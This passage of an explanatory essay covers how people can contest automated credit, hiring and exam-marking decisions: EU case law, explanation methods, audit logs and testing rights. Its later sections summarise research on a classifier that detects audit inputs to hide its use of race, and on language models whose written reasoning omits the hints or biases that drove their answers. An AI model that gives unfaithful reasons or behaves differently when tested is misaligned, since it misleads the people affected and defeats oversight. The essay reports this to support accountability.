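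The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the Court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company replied that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

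The Court held that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula does not meet this standard on its own, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. But the company cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation. If its real assessment of CK differed from the one it showed her, it must also explain the difference.

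The Court required all this on the ground that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. That supports giving them a short explanation, but it is a poor reason to leave out the formula. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. CK might not have understood this material, but somebody helping her could have used it to recalculate her score.

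Where it applies, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers the human part of a decision. A bank would have to explain how its loan officer used the score as well as how the software calculated it.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law supported it by generally denying people a right to information that would compromise a company's business secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot decide in advance that such secrets outweigh a person's right to information. A company that wants to withhold something must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that CK's expert wanted.

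Under this procedure a company can no longer judge its own claim to secrecy. But CK may never see the material that would prove the explanation she was given false, and must trust an official to examine it properly.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another person's case on 28 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. A credit agency had sent the person a three-page reply in 2018 and denied making any automated decisions. The court proceedings revealed that the agency had given companies two scores for this person, both indicating "very good creditworthiness". The agency also claimed trade secrecy but never specified which information was secret or submitted any to the court, despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and, almost six and a half years after the original complaint,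 gave the agency four weeks to explain how it had used the data.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), has specified what such an explanation should contain. A man had applied online for an electricity and gas contract in October 2023. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The authority ordered both companies to explain, in terms an average person can understand, which of his data went into the score, what mathematical and statistical principles were used to calculate it, how much each piece of data mattered and how it affected the result, and how the score could affect his chances of getting or keeping a contract.

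This is much more than American lenders have to provide. But a person has to establish that there was a decision to explain. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had upheld his right to an explanation from the credit bureau because retailers could use such scores to refuse payment by instalments or invoice. The higher court set this ruling aside because it required a finding that an automated decision had actually affected him, not just that one could have. The rule is a fair reading of a right that concerns decisions, but it is hard on people who don't know that software rejected them.

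### One refusal explained in three ways

Rosa, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank calculates her score with a simple formula and lends to anyone who gets at least 600:

S = 560 + 2I − 2D + 10J

I is her yearly income in thousands of euros, D is the percentage of that income she spends on debt payments, and J is the number of years she has been in her job. According to the bank's records, Rosa earns €40,000, spends 45% of it on debt payments and has been in her job for one year. Her score is 560 + 80 − 90 + 10 = 560, so the bank refuses.

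The record wrongly includes two loans that Rosa has paid off. Her real debt payments take 25% of her income, and with that figure she would score exactly 600 and get the loan. She doesn't yet know about the error or its effect on her application.

The bank could explain the refusal with a feature attribution, which divides the result among the inputs. One common method, Shapley values, starts with a reference applicant, replaces that person's details with Rosa's one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages over every possible order. Suppose the reference is the average applicant, who earns €45,000, spends 30% on debts, has been in the same job for five years and scores 640. Rosa scores 80 points lower. Her short time in the job accounts for 40 of those points, her debts for 30 and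 her income for 10.

Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of Rosa's application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies most like hers. If the model is complicated, this formula only approximates it, and only for applications similar to Rosa's. The bank's model is already a simple formula, so LIME would recover its weights of 2, −2 and 10.

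Attributions depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the bank compares Rosa with people who only just qualify, who on average earn €42,000, spend 32% on debts and have two years in the job, she is 40 points short. Debts now account for 26 of those points, her job for 10 and her income for 4. The main reason for the refusal has changed from her job to her debts, although the model and her data are the same. The commentary to Regulation B accepts either comparison. With three inputs the bank can list them all, but if a model has 50 inputs and the notice gives four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine whether the applicant learns that her debts counted against her.

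The bank could instead give Rosa a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to her data that would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), with a formula for finding the change:

arg min over x′ of max over λ of [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

In the formula, x is Rosa's recorded data, x′ is an altered version of that data, f is the model and y′ is the result she wants, a score of 600. The first part of the formula is large when the score for the altered data is far from 600. The second part, d, is the distance between the altered data and the original. The computer searches for the x′ that makes the total as small as possible, and raises λ until the score is close enough to 600. The result is the version of Rosa's data closest to the original that the bank would accept.

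Finding the nearest change requires a common scale for euros, percentages and years. The paper divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adds up the results. Suppose these deviations are €10,000 for income, 8 percentage points for debts and four years for time in the job. Rosa needs 40 more points. She could get them with €20,000 more income (a distance of 2), debts 20 percentage points lower (2.5) or four more years in her job (1). The bank therefore tells her that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job for five years.

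Finally, the bank could ask a language model to read the file and write her a letter. The model might write that her freelance income is irregular and her existing commitments are high, so the bank cannot be confident that she will repay. This explanation is the easiest to read, but the first reason is invented, because the formula does not consider whether income is freelance. An American lender that sent this letter would break the rule that the stated reasons must be factors the system scored.

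Each explanation gives Rosa something different to dispute. The attribution shows that her debts lowered her score, so she has a reason to ask what figure the bank used. The counterfactual points her to her job. She can argue that she changed employers only because the last one closed, or check that the bank has the right starting date, but the counterfactual gives her no reason to think about her debts. If she has never worked freelance, the letter contains an obviously false statement, which is a good reason to ask for a review. However, the bank could correct the letter and still refuse her.

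None of the three explanations includes the recorded figure of 45%, which is the only thing that would let Rosa see the mistake at once. She can ask for that figure under the GDPR, but the Court of Justice treats access to the data as separate from the explanation. The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to explain a credit profile by saying how far a change in the person's data would have altered the result. The bank's sentence about five years in the job might therefore satisfy the law without helping Rosa.

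### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind cannot give Rosa sufficient grounds to overturn the refusal. People usually find fault with an explanation by comparing it with common sense. Suppose the bank used a more complicated model and told her that she would have got the loan with debts of 44% instead of 45%. Rosa might reply that two people so similar should get the same answer. If she is right, the bank made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 44%, in which case the bank was right to refuse her.

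Similar people do not always deserve the same answer. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Any cut-off also separates some people who are almost identical.

Attributions provide even weaker evidence. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would improve Rosa's chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if common sense is right and LIME's approximation is close enough, the model must be inaccurate for some applicant similar to her. But the inaccuracy may not affect any decisions. If the model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60% when it is really 65%, a bank that requires 80% will refuse the loan either way.

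These proofs apply to someone who has only the explanation and some general rules about how lending should work. Rosa also knows facts about herself. If the attribution leads her to ask about her debts, it has helped her find the proof of the error, which is two letters from her old lenders. In practice, people may not need even that much help. The Austrian energy customer wrote to KSV1870 that he would sue to have false or incomplete data corrected. KSV1870 treated this as a request for correction, checked his score by hand and improved it, more than a year before the authority ruled that its explanation had been inadequate.

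Huang and Grote (August 2026) set a lower standard for an explanation, asking only whether it can justify a review. They find that even by this standard, counterfactuals are an inefficient way to expose errors in the data. Rosa would have discovered the error in hers only if the bank had happened to tell her that she needed debts of 25%, because she could have replied that her debts were already at that level. The bank instead told her the nearest change, which concerned her job.

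Most counterfactual methods also aim to give advice about the next application, which computer scientists call recourse. Like the advice to Hanna about a longer discussion section, this advice doesn't question the refusal. If Rosa follows it, she'll wait four years for a loan that she qualifies for today. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake. It can truthfully tell all 1,000 what would have got them the loan, so receiving such an explanation is no evidence of a mistake.

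Even as advice, a counterfactual can mislead because it changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The bank could tell Rosa that she needs an income of €60,000. But if she earned more and her debt payments stayed the same, they would take a smaller share of her income, so by the bank's own figures she would reach 600 with about €51,000.

Counterfactuals are most useful when the complaint is that a factor should not have counted at all. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he were white, he can challenge the decision without knowing how the model works. It doesn't matter that another year of experience would also have got him the interview, or that the company's software scores the extra year as a smaller change. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside objections to the ethics of a decision, so their proofs don't cover this kind of complaint.

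Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, lost out on low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual explanation could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He would still have to show that his condition caused the bad result and had little to do with his ability to do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant given the same explanation might have no supporting evidence.

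An applicant also has to get the right counterfactual from a company that would rather not provide it. The company can choose among many true counterfactuals, and "you would have got the job with a PhD" is much safer for it than one about race. Testing one protected characteristic at a time may also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept an otherwise identical white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

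Huang and Grote's solution is to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people test alternative inputs, and would show them the data the decision was based on. This would work well for Rosa. She would see the 45% figure, ask what happens at 25%, and learn that the result is an approval.

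The main objection is that answers reveal the model, and sometimes other people's data. Rosa already has her score, so three more questions, each changing one input, would give her the bank's entire formula. A bank that answered only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less, and Rosa could still prove her point. Limiting the number of questions also makes the system harder to game, but applicants who use up their questions on the wrong idea may miss the error. Case workers would reduce that risk, though Huang and Grote leave open how much this would cost. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that all this could be expensive, but they doubt that an organisation should automate decisions if it cannot help people contest them.

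### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Rosa's attribution and counterfactual were true because the bank's formula was simple enough to explain exactly. Most methods for explaining complex models only approximate what the model does. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, Douglas (2025) argues that such explanations are too unreliable to overturn unfair decisions, and that full automation should be allowed only with models that people can interpret. This rule would remove many false reasons, but it would not have helped Rosa, because her bank refused her by mistake even though its model was about as interpretable as possible.

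*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that attributions can hide what a model does. Using data on whether defendants would reoffend, the researchers built a classifier that based its predictions for real people on their race. LIME works by testing altered copies of a person's record, and many of these do not look like real people. The classifier detected these copies and used a harmless feature for them instead, so LIME usually reported that feature as the main reason. A company would have to build such a classifier deliberately, but a defendant who received only the attribution could not have detected the deception.

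Language models can give false reasons without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers. In one test, they showed the models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the prompt suggested an answer, and one model's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers examined mentioned the nudge.

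Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, were longer on average than its faithful ones, so length and detail do not guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

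*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied hiring, which is closer to the decisions that people contest. Several language models screened job applicants whose race and gender the researchers varied. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. They could also infer these characteristics from clues such as which college someone attended. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so a rejected applicant who read it would have found only ordinary professional reasons.

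Models do better when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether the second is larger than the first. A model that argues for "yes" both times must have made up at least one of its arguments. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, did so in 0.04%. These results are encouraging for ordinary questions of fact, but the test only detects contradictions, so it would miss a model that consistently marks down graduates of one college.

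These models are all old now, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The hints were also artificial, so the results don't show that three quarters of refusal letters are false. They do show that a convincing reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision. Changing one fact and rerunning the case to see whether the result changes, as the experiments did, gives better evidence.

### Whether human reasons are any better

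A bank could reply that its loan officers make up reasons too. Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people do this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Huang and Grote note the related worry that people hold software to a higher standard than the human institutions it replaces.

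Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, describes how administrative courts use an authority's written reasons to reconstruct how it reached a decision and check that it stayed within the law. If an official writes that an applicant's income is too low, a court can check that reason against the rule and the payslips without knowing the official's state of mind. Szot is concerned that neither the court nor the applicant can trace an opaque system's decision in this way, so the applicant has to prove an error without access to the system's logic.

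Some checks on human reasons work equally well on reasons given by software. Anyone can compare a stated reason with the file, and Rosa's letter about freelance income would fail that check whether a person or a program wrote it. A court can also ask whether the reason would justify the decision if it were true, and whether the bank applies it to other customers.

Questioning works less well with a language model. A loan officer can remember, at least partly, what she thought at the time, and a lawyer can catch her contradicting herself. A language model asked later why it refused Rosa will write a new explanation from the text it is given, and that explanation may be no more accurate than the first. The officer also risks her job if she lies. To create a similar incentive with software, the law has to hold the bank responsible for every reason it sends out.

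The bank's reply is a good one for many decisions, because if a stated reason is true, lawful and sufficient, it may not matter much whether it was the real cause. But discrimination cases often depend on the real cause, and an employer can nearly always find a respectable reason to reject someone. The real cause is easier to test when the decision comes from a model than when it comes from a recruiter, who can't forget an applicant and judge him again under a different name. An employer can rerun an application through a model with only the name changed in seconds, provided it has kept the application and the same version of the model.

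## What records must be kept so a decision can be checked

Checks simpler than a rerun also depend on records. Hanna cannot show that the software misread her exam if the university kept her mark but deleted the text. An audit trail is the stored record that lets someone reconstruct and check a particular decision.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose Hanna appeals, and the university asks a lecturer who had no part in the marking to find out how she got 60. The lecturer would need nine things.

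| Item | In Hanna's case | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The scan of her handwritten exam | What she wrote |
| Input as parsed | The text that the handwriting program produced | Whether the software marked her words or a misreading of them |
| Model version | The exact release, not just the product's name | Which system gave the mark, and so which evidence about errors is relevant |
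| Instructions and marking scheme | The full prompt, including the criteria | Whether the university used the criteria it had published |
| Settings | For example, how much randomness it allowed | How far the mark could depend on chance |
| Raw output | Everything the model returned | Whether the model gave the 60 or a later step changed it |
| Cut-off | 65, with the date and the name of whoever set it | Whether the university applied the same rule to everyone |
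| Human actions | Who opened, changed or approved the result, and when | Whether a person could have considered her case |
| Notice | The rejection letter and the date it went out | What she knew, and when her time to appeal began |

Records must include the model's raw output, which is easy to overlook once there is a final mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models score Brazilian practice essays on five skills, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. When a model returned a score that was not on the scale, as sometimes happened, the program moved it to the nearest permitted score and rounded ties down, so 100 became 80. Sunkavalli kept the original values. In a real exam, a student whose record contained only the 80 could not discover that the model had put her halfway between 80 and 120.

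Records of when people acted can disprove a claim of human review but rarely prove one. If an administrator approved 300 rejections in the same second, nobody considered them individually. But a tutor who had Hanna's essay open for 20 minutes may still not have read it.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The article does not mention helping a person check a decision about her.

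It also says little about what a log must contain. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For exam marking, a provider could argue that a time, a case number and a final mark are enough. Hanna could reply that Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and that nobody can trace a mark without the text and the prompt. Her argument is better, but she would not need to make it if there were a specific list for exam marking.

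Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that minimum. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep their logs under financial services law instead.

Under Article 18 of the Act, the provider must keep technical documentation about the system's design available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on sale or into use. An official could therefore read how the marking software was supposed to work years after the university had deleted all its records of how the software marked Hanna. The authorities can also demand logs from the provider, according to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. These articles give Hanna no similar right, so she would have to ask for her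 own data under the GDPR.

Six months is short compared with the time people have to bring a legal claim. In the United States, someone who suspects discrimination at work generally has 180 days to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. This becomes 300 days if a state or local agency enforces a similar law, although for age discrimination only a state law and a state agency count, according to the EEOC's *Time Limits For Filing A Charge*. An employer that deleted its logs after six months could do so almost four months before the longer deadline. American employers have their own record-keeping rules, so this comparison is relevant only to whether six months is a sensible minimum. European cases can take even longer. The Dutch authority's 2026 fine against Uber covered suspensions from as early as 2018.

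A deployer could avoid the problem by reading the Act's wording as a whole, since it calls for logs to be kept for an appropriate period. If people have 300 days to challenge a decision, 180 days is hard to call appropriate. But the Act lets the deployer decide what is appropriate, even though the deployer is the one who may be sued.

Like the other high-risk rules, these logging duties do not apply to exam marking, recruitment or credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Under the transitional rule for older systems, a private employer could keep using a product from earlier in 2027 after that date without keeping these logs, provided the product is unchanged. Deployers still have a practical reason to keep records now, because they may need them to explain what they did with someone's data when the GDPR requires it.

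### Why a rerun may give a different score

Anyone with Rosa's data and her bank's formula can recalculate her score of 560. But a reviewer who runs Hanna's essay through a language model again may get a mark other than 60, even if nobody made a mistake.

One cause is chance. A language model writes its answer in small pieces. It gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws an unlikely piece, and at zero it should always take the most likely one. Computers generate random draws from a starting number called a seed, so a reviewer with the same seed could in principle repeat them. The service Sunkavalli used did not let customers set the seed.

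Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian essays three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. When the same model marked the same essay again, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points on a 1,000-point scale. The temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of this variation, depending on the model. Setting it to zero therefore reduces the variation a lot, but only one model's scores became completely repeatable.

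More structured marking can reduce the variation. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 exam scripts four times by answering 28 yes-or-no questions about each. Two runs differed by an average of 0.58 marks out of 40, but only 49% of students got the same total all four times. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) found a similar gap between overall and individual consistency. Its steadiest model had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but its runs gave an answer exactly the same score only 72% of the time. Because the 0.992 describes the marking overall, a university that quoted it to Hanna would tell her very little about her own essay.

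Model updates can cause much larger differences. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, the equivalent of 13 marks out of 100. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than its predecessor. If the university reran Hanna's essay on a newer model and got 47, it could not conclude that her original 60 was too high.

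Those models had different names, so a university could have recorded which one it used. But a provider may be able to give a new version the same name without telling its customers. To detect this, a university can regularly re-mark the same set of essays. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes, while detecting the smallest change required about 100.

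The university may also be unable to run the old model. Sonnet 4's provider classed it as a legacy model partway through the study and cut off Sunkavalli's access. A reviewer could try to allow for the change by comparing how the old and new models marked the same essays. Sunkavalli could remove almost all of the average difference between two versions using 100 essays that people had also marked. The models still disagreed about individual essays, so this adjustment is useful for comparing two year groups but is much weaker evidence about Hanna.

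### A score near the pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is 70, and a student's essay would average 69 over many runs of the software, with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, she will pass about 37% of the time, and a student whose essay averages 71 will fail about 37% of the time. If the software rounds to whole marks, so that 69.5 counts as 70, the first student will pass about 43% of the time. The university has no reason to treat either student's result as a judgment of the work.

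Letting students ask for reruns until they pass would be worse. With five runs, the first student has a 90% chance of passing at least once, so persistent students would have an advantage over students who accept their first mark. The university could abuse reruns too, by marking an essay five times and keeping the lowest score. The audit trail must therefore include every run, and the university should decide how many runs count before it sees any scores.

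Averaging removes most of the luck. The average of nine runs has a standard deviation of 1, which cuts the student's chance of passing to 16%. Averaging 36 runs cuts it to about 2%. She would then fail almost every time, even though she might deserve to pass. Sunkavalli found that averaging made scores more stable but no closer to human marks, because a model that marks too harshly does so on every run.

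Error rates at a pass mark can be very high. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays were passed by human markers but failed by one of the cheaper models. After Sunkavalli corrected for the model's average harshness, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The human scores were imperfect too, and newer models may do better, but Sunkavalli concluded that none of the 12 models should decide alone who passes.

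A fair rule would stop the software from deciding cases near the pass mark. The university could announce that a person who hasn't seen the software's mark will mark every essay it scores between 64 and 76, which is within two standard deviations of 70. The student with an average of 69 would get a human mark about 94% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 67 would take less work, but students near 67 would have the same problem.

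If places are unlimited, the university could reread only the essays that fall short and let students who passed by luck keep their passes. If places are limited, a student who passed by luck may take someone else's place, so the university should reread essays on both sides of the pass mark.

The main objection is cost. In the UK experiment by Corsi and colleagues, machine marks clustered around 61, so a range of six marks either side of Hanna's cut-off of 65 might include most of the class. Automation would then save the university very little. But if the software cannot reliably tell most students apart near the cut-off, the university should not use it to decide who meets it.

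### Logs that reveal tampering

A record is weak evidence if the organisation being challenged can rewrite it. After Hanna complains, someone at the university might add a note saying that a tutor had read her essay, and date it before the rejection. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and even a one-letter change gives a completely different one. Each entry in the log gets a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If r₅₀₀ is entry 500 and H is the hash function, then

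h₅₀₀ = H(h₄₉₉, r₅₀₀)

In a hash chain, each log entry has a code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 500, the codes stored for that entry and every later one no longer match.

The university controls the log, so it could change entry 500 and recalculate every later code. To prevent this, it can regularly send the latest code to an outside organisation, which records when it arrived and keeps a copy the university cannot change. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, uses checkpoints of this kind, with seals and timestamps. This does not require a public blockchain. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes an ordinary log inside an organisation, with occasional codes stored elsewhere. The technique is well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points to Certificate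 Transparency, a public system that uses similar methods to log the certificates that identify websites.

A hash chain does not prove that the log is complete. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that if the newest entries disappear, the remaining links still fit together and the log passes the check. An outside checkpoint would reveal the loss of entries it covers, but not the loss of later entries or the absence of a decision that never reached the log. The system can reduce this risk by releasing a result only after it has safely stored the record. It may then store a decision that it never delivers, so the log needs a separate entry for the notice.

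Hanna could help protect the record herself. If her rejection letter included the code for her entry, the university could not later replace the entry or claim it never existed.

Even a perfect log proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the university made them. If the handwriting program read "causal" as "casual", or a tutor falsely recorded that he had read the essay, the log will preserve that false entry. The log can also prove which marking scheme the university used, but someone has to examine the scheme itself to determine whether it was a sound way to judge psychology essays.

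### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes evidentiary rights, which would let people obtain and use this kind of evidence without suing. People could verify that the organisation processed their data correctly, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether a different input would have changed the result.

The test would run on a website where the person changes her application and sees the new score, its margin of uncertainty and her new ranking. She would have 30 days to ask for access and could make up to 50 queries. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision and keep its logs for three years. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would be in her favour, as it can be in court when someone fails to preserve evidence.

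Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when the employer requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She then restores the year and changes her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon, and the score is 0.58. The employer must explain why these differences are legitimate, but it doesn't have to hire her. People who don't know what to try would get a standard set of 10 to 15 queries covering characteristics such as age and race.

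A change would count as grounds for appeal if it turned a rejection into an acceptance, moved a person by more than 15 percentile points, or moved a person near the cut-off by more than 5 points. Three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also count.

Stewart allows for some randomness in the percentile rules, based on informal tests, but not in the rule about changed outcomes. The student with an average of 69 could therefore make five meaningless changes to her essay, such as adding a space, and have a 90% chance of passing at least once. A fairer test would run the original and the altered version several times each and compare the averages. With five runs of each and a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a difference of four marks would be reasonably good evidence. Fifty queries would then cover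 the original and nine alternatives.

Stewart also gives education a lower priority than employment, housing and credit. Hanna would get only limited access, or would have to use a representative, even though the result could keep her out of a profession.

### What the court cases show

Stewart supports the proposal with a review of 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, or 93%, while people without access succeeded in 1 of 11. For those with access, success rates stayed between 92% and 94% regardless of the quality of the explanation. The four people who received detailed explanations but no other evidence all lost.

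Stewart says the difference between 9% and 93% almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and how far they get, so it does not show that access would raise someone's chance of winning by that much. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases can usually do this, so his measure of access partly reflects how strong the case was.

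Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Stewart coded the cases alone, although he rechecked 50 of them and mostly reached the same result. In his text, he describes disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as losses despite access to evidence, but his list of cases shows all three as having no access. He counts the Dutch SyRI case as a success with full access, although the government never revealed its risk models and lost partly for that reason. He also leaves out the Houston teachers, who successfully argued that they could not check their scores.

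The group without access has only 11 cases, so a few changes can shift its success rate noticeably. Moving SyRI there and adding Houston as a success would raise the rate from 1 in 11 to 3 in 13, or 23%. That is still far below 93%, but the two cases suggest that people can also win when a court holds the lack of evidence against the organisation that withheld it. Stewart's rule on missing model versions is based on the same idea.

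His better argument is that a claim should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the other side has all the evidence. This would justify giving Hanna her record even if most people who saw theirs still lost.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Keeping complete records of everyone an organisation judges creates a privacy risk. A recruiter would hold thousands of rejected applicants' CVs, some with details of their health or family, and a hacker could steal them. Three years seems longer than necessary if people have only 30 days to request a test, although some may sue later. It would be better to keep the full record until the last deadline for a challenge has passed, and longer only if someone brings a challenge. The organisation could also give each person a copy with the notice, so that they could keep the evidence for as long as they wanted.

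A log can also hold hashes, which are codes calculated from data. *Mandato* uses them in place of some sensitive data, so that the organisation can later prove what the data were without storing them all in the log. Each hash needs a random secret mixed in, because otherwise anyone could discover a mark by calculating the hash of every number from 0 to 100. A hash can only confirm a copy that still exists, so if the university deletes the scan of Hanna's handwritten exam and she has no copy, the hash can't be used to recover it.

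Staff have privacy interests too. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signed entries can expose people to pressure, and would allow people to sign under pseudonyms. The university could replace the marker's name with a number in Hanna's copy and show the name only to the reviewer.

Letting applicants compare themselves with others is harder to reconcile with privacy. Stewart would let people compare their treatment with similar cases, but his testing website would not show them anyone else's information. Maria could learn her rank from a percentile, but not whether the employer interviewed a younger engineer with the same experience. Somebody with access to both files would have to make that comparison for her.

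Companies will object that testing reveals their trade secrets. Stewart replies that people would see how the system responds but not its code, and that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model. This is convincing for a large neural network but not for a simple formula like the one Rosa's bank used. Fifty queries would be enough to work out a formula that multiplies each of 50 inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Showing only a pass or a fail would protect the formula better but hide smaller effects. If the company still objects, an authority or a court could decide what to disclose, as in C-203/22.

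The company might also cheat by making its system behave well only when it detects a test, as the classifier that fooled LIME did. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and penalise companies that treat test queries differently. Logs of both test queries and ordinary ones would help to prove that a company had done so.

The computing is cheap. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 model calls, or less than half a cent each. At that price, 10,000 rejected applicants could each use all 50 queries for about $2,100 in total, though longer answers or more expensive models would raise the total. Stewart estimates that the testing system would cost less than 10% of the cost of deployment. He bases this partly on American credit disputes, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle and number about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers. His estimate is probably too low for exams,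 because rereading an essay takes a lecturer more work than checking a debt takes a credit bureau.

The hardest requirement to meet is keeping the old model available. A university that runs its own software can store a copy, but one that rents a language model depends on the provider, which may withdraw it within months. The university could insist on a contract that guarantees access until the deadline for appeals, or choose a model it can download and keep. If it does neither, a presumption in the student's favour seems fair even though the provider withdrew the model, because the university chose the provider and Hanna had no say. The presumption need not give her a place on the course. It could mean only that the university can no longer rely on the 60 and must pay someone to mark her essay.

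## How an appeal to a human reviewer works

A complete record helps Hanna only if somebody has to look at it and has the power to change her result. Two universities could both truthfully tell applicants that a human reviews every appeal, yet offer very different reviews. One might let her appeal for free to a lecturer who marks the essay again. The other might charge her £100 and have an administrator confirm that the software ran without an error message.

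The rules differ widely between existing schemes. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute information that certain companies keep on file about them. The EU's Platform Work Directive lets drivers, couriers and others who work through apps have decisions such as a suspension reviewed. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* barely covers appeals and mainly sets out which decisions federal departments must leave to a human.

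### Filing an appeal and waiting for the result

In 2020, students in England could appeal their grades only through their schools. The Platform Work Directive lets workers request a review themselves or, where national law allows, through a representative. This is a better rule because some people cannot write a persuasive complaint, and others have a school or union that is unwilling to help.

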